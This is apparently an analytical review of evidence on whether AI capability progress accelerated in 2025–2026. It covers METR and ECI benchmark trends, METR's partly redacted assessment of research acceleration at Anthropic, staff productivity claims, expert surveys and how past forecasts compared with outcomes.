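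The first half of the argument has some support. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, found that the gains from reasoning models had come mostly without larger training runs. The leading score on FrontierMath, for example, rose from about 10% to 25% in the first ten months of 2025.

A temporary acceleration would still have lasting effects. Two years of doublings every three and a half months would multiply the time horizon by about 115, compared with about 11 at the old seven-month rate. When the old rate resumed, the time horizon would be about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been, putting models two years ahead of the old schedule. A forecaster who looked only at the rates before and after the acceleration would miss this gain.

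The post's author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but public data had not clearly shown one by the summer of 2026. A straight line fitted to the nine ECI records from September 2024 to December 2025 rises by about 13 points a year and predicts 160.7 for 9 June 2026. Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. The difference is well within the error, but a slowdown would put the score below the line.

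A commenter on the post thought the slowdown was already visible on METR's 80% horizon, which demands more reliability than the 50% one. On that measure, progress seemed to have returned to its old slope after o3 in April 2025. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. By the following spring, though, the 80% graph had the same general shape as the 50% graph, according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The earlier gap between the two may have been specific to a few models, or noise.

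### Mathematics and code

Epoch AI cautions that the three metrics that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

METR's difficult cases in November, designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments, fit this explanation but don't establish it. Models could be weak at judgment and still be improving at it faster than before. Measuring an acceleration requires several years of scores, which tests of judgment don't have yet.

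The time horizon also leaves out much of what makes software work hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself described between its original tasks and real ones: a computer could score every task, none involved other agents, resources were rarely limited, and few tasks penalized mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times came from a very small and unrepresentative group. These problems mostly affect what a horizon of, say, five hours means, and they affect the trend only if models have improved at different speeds on tasks like these and on messier work.

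Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using companies' data on real research tasks. Agents do succeed less often on real tasks than on METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that they succeed at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, months after METR's graph had reached 50% success on 16-hour tasks. But the 46% was up from 23% in March, so success on real tasks has been rising quickly too.

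On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. We would expect this if the acceleration came from training aimed at particular kinds of work. But there are so few scores from before reasoning models that the test could easily have missed a moderate change of slope.

WeirdML uses unusual tasks, which should favour a system that adapts well to new problems. If reasoning models had become much faster learners in general, their progress on these tasks should have sped up too. That it did not is slight evidence against the idea that faster learning caused the acceleration elsewhere, though WeirdML is only one benchmark and its limit of five attempts leaves little room to learn from mistakes.

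### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The most discussed departure from the trend came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the AECI, which includes some of Anthropic's private benchmarks, Mythos scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier leading models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic's estimate of how much its progress had sped up depended heavily on where it placed the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. If the last segment is short enough, one high score at the end of the series can give that segment almost any slope.

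Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was only about one point above the earlier trend line. Mythos therefore looks like a jump by one model rather than a faster rate of progress across models. A much larger model could produce such a jump, as GPT-3 probably did in 2020. But Opus 4.7 came too soon to show whether Mythos sped up Anthropic's later research, because most of the work on Opus 4.7 would have been finished before Mythos could help.

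The industry-wide ECI frontier has no comparable jump. Mythos isn't in Epoch AI's public data, and each of the 13 reasoning records is within about two points of the fitted line. Anthropic's public models did improve unusually fast. Its best ECI score rose 12.5 points between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, or about 23 points a year. But Anthropic was three points behind Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and held the record by June, so some of its extra speed was catching up, which doesn't move the frontier.

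The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady rate of progress, but argues that evidence from unreleased models contradicts this. METR had access to such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of it.

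### Whether better learning came first

Scores on the ARC benchmarks, the best-known tests of new-task learning, have risen enormously since late 2024. If that improvement sped up AI progress in general, broad capability indices should have started rising faster at the same time or somewhat later.

The first part of the record fits the idea that progress accelerates once systems can learn new tasks quickly. Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when the ECI and METR's time horizons also appear to have started rising faster. But the same models produced both changes, so the timing can't show that one caused the other. Training models to reason step by step may have separately improved their ability to learn new tasks and their mathematics.

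The later record fits less well. The steepest rises came afterwards, on ARC-AGI-2 between May 2025 and July 2026 and on ARC-AGI-3 between March and September 2026, but the public ECI shows no second bend of similar size. If the rate had doubled at the start of 2026, the line through the earlier records would have reached about 166.4 by 9 June. Fable 5 scored well below that, at 162.5, and the top of its 90% interval is 165.8. A smaller change is still possible, because a rise of a third, from 13 points a year to about 17, would have added only two points by June. That is close to the gap between Fable 5 and the line at the old rate.

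Steady general progress, without any special advance in learning, could also explain much of the rise in ARC scores. The ARC-AGI-2 record went from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months. At 14 points a year, the ECI frontier gains about 16 points in that time, which would lift a score from 3% to roughly 55% on a benchmark as steep as OTIS Mock AIME. Practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the rest.

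A delay could hide a real effect. Developers need time to teach new skills to a better learner, and the results appear only when they release the next model. If that takes a year, the ARC gains of mid-2026 would affect the ECI in 2027. But a long, unspecified delay makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any later acceleration would seem to confirm it. Anyone who expects a delay should specify its length before the scores come in.

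The lack of a second bend is some evidence against the idea that better in-context learning keeps speeding up general progress. But it provides little evidence about what would happen if systems could retain what they learn, because neither ARC nor most of the benchmarks behind the ECI test that ability.

Comparing companies would be more informative than comparing two rising curves. If the ability to learn new tasks speeds up later progress, companies whose models lead on tests of that ability should gain more ECI points over the following year than rivals with similar overall scores. Only a handful of companies are near the frontier, and they copy each other's methods quickly, so it would probably take several rounds of releases to distinguish a real difference from noise.

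## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies often use their best models internally before anyone outside can test them, so public benchmark scores lag behind a company's progress and reveal little about its causes. Some of the missing data became public in 2026. OpenAI published the most detail about its own research, while Anthropic gave an outside group, METR, the deepest access.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

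From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had a team at Anthropic that put in the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment that METR published on 5 November. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. According to METR's own list, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic also shared:

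- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- code output and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys of how much AI helped

In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have resolved the question.

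Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

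Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. But METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so it probably wasn't trying to confirm a view it already held.

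### The estimate and its causes

METR estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Some summaries present these two numbers as a confidence interval, but they are the team's judgement.

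METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the old rate was 10 points a year and the new one is 20, for example, an 80% share means AI is responsible for 8 of the 10 extra points. Without that extra help, progress would be 12 points a year, so AI would be multiplying the rate by about 1.7.

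The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9, because ruling out compute leaves other possible causes, such as more or better staff. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a different cause that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that a large part of the speed-up could be due to inputs, such as spending, growing faster than before. They did not settle what share AI was responsible for.

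METR also looked for obstacles that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or of compute for experiments. It found no significant ones, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Without such obstacles, the rate could keep rising, but a single change from 1 to 1.9 is equally consistent with the rate staying at its new level.

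### Whether AI had doubled the pace by August

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure further improvement.

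The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

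The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. It attracted attention because, under Anthropic's safety policy, a dramatic acceleration of research is a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the policy's early-warning threshold by then.

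### A late gain from reasoning training

The strongest objection to METR's explanation came from a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry-wide frontier on the ECI started rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was OpenAI's, whose models then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024, but they did by about the same amount in late 2025, which is visible in the public ECI without any internal data.

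Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning produced both, and Anthropic got the benefit later.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out. A company could gain a lot by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, even if its total compute grew no faster than before. METR also concedes part of the objection, since it thinks other causes mattered in late 2025 and acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

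The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's objection, though. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a reasoning mode, in February 2025, about eight months before the acceleration that METR measured. The objection works only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training long after introducing it. METR saw Anthropic's reinforcement learning figures and might be able to say whether that happened, but the figures are not public.

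A one-time gain from reasoning training also wouldn't explain a rate that kept rising during 2026. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of the year and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, nostalgebraist could be mostly right about late 2025 and METR mostly right about autumn 2026.

If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should speed up a second time, because it has agents of similar ability. If reasoning training caused it, OpenAI has already had its speed-up, and Anthropic's rate of progress should level off. The public ECI frontier shows no second change of slope so far, which favours nostalgebraist's explanation, but the frontier leaves out unreleased models.

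### How the result depends on the models included

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on models that Anthropic had not released, some of which finished training only in September or October. The Haiku 5.5 system card gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which did not include the newest internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways, including versions that allow for a one-time jump when Mythos arrived.

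| Models and method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, with the newest internal ones (METR) | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, without the newest internal ones (Haiku 5.5 system card) | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 times |
| METR's full range across different analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| A jump at Mythos and a new slope from then on (dprkay) | 1.63 times |
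| A jump at Mythos and a new slope ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make their successors' gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 would understate Anthropic's progress.

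The jump matters because fitting a straight line makes one unusually good model look like part of a faster trend. dprkay reads the current trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15 and an extra 14 points over a year. The 5.8-point jump at Mythos Preview would account for about 40% of those extra points. Explaining the rest would still require a faster rate, which is roughly what dprkay's versions show.

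The cause of the jump is also unclear. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos might have used more compute than the company's trend predicted, since leaked information described it as part of a new, larger class of model. If so, progress might slow again once compute returned to trend. That explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence that compute wasn't the cause. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the compute trend, and that the smaller Opus models released after it were below the trend.

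Those Opus models have since improved even faster than the Mythos line, at about 35 points a year in dprkay's version. They can't keep that up for long without overtaking it. Anthropic may be training its smaller models on the output of the larger ones, which would let them catch up without speeding up the company's best results. dprkay also warns that all these patterns could be noise, because the error bars on the scores are very wide.

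### Staff productivity and automated work

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

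METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the company's staff survey revealed little about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely to be literally true. AI would have to be as useful as getting four hours of work from every technical employee for each hour they spend, including time spent thinking and in meetings. A literal factor of 12 would mean doing a 40-hour week's work in less than three and a half hours.

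Experiments could replace these guesses, but they have become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a METR trial that began in August 2025, after an earlier trial had found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. Those who expected to benefit most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the gain from AI. The researchers also couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several agents running at once.

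Lines of code are easy to count but are a poor measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day as before. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research work Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. But the share can't rise above 100%, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than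 the first. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

### Why a twelvefold gain can coexist with a doubling

Automating 26% of the work may speed up research only a little. If Claude did that share without supervision and gave no help with the rest, the same staff could finish everything in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Help with the other 74% would increase the speed-up, but the index measures only the work Claude leads.

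Individual productivity can rise much faster than research output, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who used to make one chart and now makes 12 is 12 times as productive at making charts, but the extra 11 may not be worth much. Research also needs compute, which limits how much extra labour can add. Under the formulas behind the earlier examples, even a genuine twelvefold gain in labour would multiply research output by only about 3.5 if labour can partly replace compute, and by 1.85 if it replaces compute poorly.

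Faster research then has to produce better models, and part of that improvement normally comes from larger training runs. If larger runs account for half of the usual yearly gain and keep growing at the same pace, doubling the speed of algorithmic research would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Making overall progress 1.9 times as fast would require algorithmic progress to be 2.8 times as fast.

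At OpenAI, the number of experiments has also not kept pace with AI use and code output. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that researchers' use of AI, measured in tokens, had grown by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had followed the same trend, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. Grendel1209 considers this evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's and should provide similar help.

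A flat number of experiments suggests that heavy AI use and rising code output are poor evidence of how fast a company's research is moving. Research could still be speeding up, because OpenAI's chip supply limits how many experiments its staff can run, and AI may help them choose better ones.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with how often AI succeeds at employees' actual tasks. At Google, AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, it completes 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes, a figure Naam raised to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Converting a model's ECI score into a time horizon gives roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

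Naam acknowledges that insiders can be up to ten times as fast as the people who were timed on METR's tasks, which explains part of the gap. If the full factor of ten applied, a threefold or fourfold gap would remain. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap between the length of tasks AI can manage on benchmarks and at work is widening. A constant gap, however large, would not affect the growth rate. If AI always managed tasks one-thirtieth as long at work as on benchmarks, both horizons would double at the same time. But OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. If this continues, benchmarks overstate how much progress on real research has sped up.

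Four months is a short period for such a comparison, since METR's recent trend would produce only about one doubling in that time. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Suppose employees at first give agents only the easier half of their hour-long tasks, and the agents complete 60% of them. Employees then get better agents and give them all their hour-long tasks. If the new agents complete 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half, the success rate is still 60%, even though the agents have improved a lot.

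Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, so his findings can't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. But they give a reason to doubt that faster growth on the AECI means equally faster growth in what models can do at work. METR shares some of this doubt, since it limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

### What these figures reveal about learning

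None of these studies measured how quickly AI systems learn new tasks. Staff told METR that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, which a model can do with skills it acquired in training. METR's assessment is therefore evidence about the research feedback loop but gives little support to the claim in *Levels of AGI*.

The difference between insiders and other skilled programmers is more relevant. If an insider needs 12 minutes for a task that takes an equally able newcomer two hours, the difference comes mostly from learning on the job. If a model matches the newcomer but starts every session without that experience, its horizon will look ten times shorter at work than on METR's tasks. A model that could learn a company's code and habits as a new employee does should gradually close this gap. Naam's finding that the overall gap has widened is slight evidence that the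 models in use at OpenAI hadn't yet narrowed this part of it, although a harder mix of tasks could hide an improvement.

AI companies probably already have records they could use to test whether a model learns on the job. They could keep the model fixed and compare how many corrections it needs on its first and fiftieth tasks in the same codebase, with and without its stored notes. Repeating the comparison for each new model would show whether models were getting better at learning on the job. To test whether this learning speeds up AI progress, a company could let randomly chosen research teams use models with stored notes and measure whether those teams improved their part of the next model faster than the others.

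## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Most surveys of AI experts cover when AI will reach some level of ability. A few also cover whether progress will speed up. Some of the older forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, which ran in December 2024. The surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

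Each participant in these surveys answers only one of the three questions about what happens next. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the results from October 2023.

| Question | Responses | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| If AI does nearly all research and development, could the feedback make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years? | 299 | about an even chance that the argument is broadly correct |
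| Will the rate of technological progress rise dramatically (for example, tenfold) after HLMI? | 298 | 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| Will machines be vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI? | 282 | 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

Answers varied widely around the even chance in the first row. About 47% of respondents called the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct, and 29% called it likely or quite likely. On the second question, the typical respondent expected a dramatic speed-up eventually, but not soon after human-level AI.

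Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the medians were the same in 2016, except that the last figure was 50% instead of 60%. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner without becoming much more confident that progress would then speed up sharply. None of the three questions mentions the ability to learn new tasks, so the answers bear on the research feedback loop more than on the claim in *Levels of AGI*.

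The surveys also asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 67% and 10% in 2016. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that progress accelerated over the respondents' careers. The answers are weak evidence about the shape of that progress, because each researcher judged "faster" by their own standard.

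### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked about acceleration more precisely in a small pilot study published in August 2025 (METR 2025). The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

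The pilot measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a model uses twice the computation of its predecessor, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, a millionfold in all, matching that increase in two years would require growth of 1,000-fold a year.

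The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up, and neither expected much faster growth in physical computation. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%, perhaps because many of them already expected such systems. Supposing that AI succeeded at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

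Even if the threefold acceleration happened, two fast years could reflect a temporary spurt, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or a continuing acceleration. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small, and says the experts weren't representative of their field.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions regularly. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The institute designed that wave's questions to collect forecasts about AI-driven improvements in AI development, which some experts believe will lead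 to an explosion of capabilities.

In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because that bar is high, a date of 2050 could come from someone who expects slow progress or from someone who expects fast progress towards a very distant goal.

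### How wording and respondents change the answers

In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. HLMI should be able to do every job, or nearly every job, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart.

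The form of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Analysts must also use judgement to turn each person's three answers into a curve and to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

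In LEAP, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked experts what share of panellists would eventually choose each as the closest match to what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a probability, but the institute corrected the wording after commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected. Experts who expect different outcomes can give the same answer to this question. One might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of rapid progress that everyone would recognise, while another might be certain that the outcome will be ambiguous and that 23 panellists in 100 will call it rapid.

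Researchers also disagree about which milestones AI has already reached. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists. It also reports that 26.2% said AI that can improve itself already exists, while 35% thought it would take between 3 and 25 years. Researchers who disagree about whether AGI exists can't mean the same thing when they forecast how fast AI will progress after it.

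Survey results also depend heavily on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Staff at AI companies see models before the public does, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to take those jobs. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably contains too few AI company staff, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues where it recruits. Only about 10% of the researchers it contacted that year responded.

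Differences between samples can look like changes of opinion. In a 2012–13 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040–2050. The corresponding date in AI Impacts' first survey, a few years later, was 2061. AI progressed rapidly between the two surveys, so the later date probably reflects different respondents and questions more than a belief that progress had slowed.

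### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Most forecasters underestimated progress on hard benchmarks. Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and later compared his and other people's forecasts with the results. The table uses figures from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
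| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

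In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed errors affecting 42% of FrontierMath problems, which may account for some of the later rise in scores. The fixes can't explain the 40% score at the end of 2025, which was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later.

The largest miss was in original mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

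Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows worse results for public predictions. Of the five it had settled by 4 September 2026, four had missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, and five is a very small sample. The two records also cover different kinds of forecast. AI has beaten expectations on tests but has often disappointed people who expected it to replace workers quickly.

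*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Assessments put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later ones put it nearer 75%. Todd now gives 70–90%, citing a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. At 65% of the predicted pace, a development the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16. These averages cover very different measures. In September 2026, the leading company's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, above the scenario's $38 billion.

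A good grade so far is only limited support for the scenario's account of acceleration. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* has a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027 and then estimates how much AI multiplies the pace of research at each later milestone. Its most dramatic predictions are therefore still untested, and they could be completely wrong even if the scenario is fairly accurate about 2025 and 2026.

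Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, pushed back their date for "weakly general AI" between 2025 and mid-2026, even as benchmark results improved. In late July, the date on the site's question list was 23 August 2028. The question requires one system to meet a specific set of conditions, so difficulty with a single condition can delay the date while AI improves at everything else.

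A forecast date can also move later without forecasters expecting slower progress. Suppose they think an event has a 25% chance of happening in any given year. The median date is always about 2.4 years away, so if a year passes without the event, the date moves a year later even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Why underestimates don't prove acceleration

A forecast can be far too low even when progress is steady. Suppose capability rises by the same amount every year, and benchmark scores follow the S-shaped curve used for the ECI. The table below shows how the scores might rise. Its last row shows what someone would predict in year 1 by adding the same number of percentage points each year.

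| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 5% | 19% | 51% | 83% |
| Straight-line forecast | | | 33% | 47% |

The forecast is 18 points too low in year 2 and 36 points too low in year 3, even though the underlying rate never changed. Todd made this kind of mistake, and says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

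His other mistake was about the rate of progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the ECI frontier gained 8.3 points a year before the change and 15.5 after. A forecast halfway between those rates, about 12 points a year, would be roughly 3.6 points too low after one year and 7.2 after two, even if progress didn't accelerate further. Misses like these are evidence that the higher rate has lasted rather than that it is still rising.

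Forecasts made after people have corrected such mistakes are more informative. If someone predicts that each year's ECI gain will match the previous year's, a single rise in the rate will make one forecast clearly too low, and the next ones should be about right, whereas a rate that keeps rising will make the forecast too low every year. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. That fits a fast but fairly steady rate, although he also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration. One person's forecasts over less than a year can't settle whether progress is accelerating.

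Some forecasters have changed their minds about the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that progress in 2026 will be a decent amount faster than in 2025, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research. Its author had previously expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025. The post also raises the author's estimate of what models can already do. On large software tasks whose results are easy to check, their 50% time horizon seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the four times the author had expected. A forecaster who learns at once that models are more capable than expected and that they are improving faster can easily confuse the two findings.

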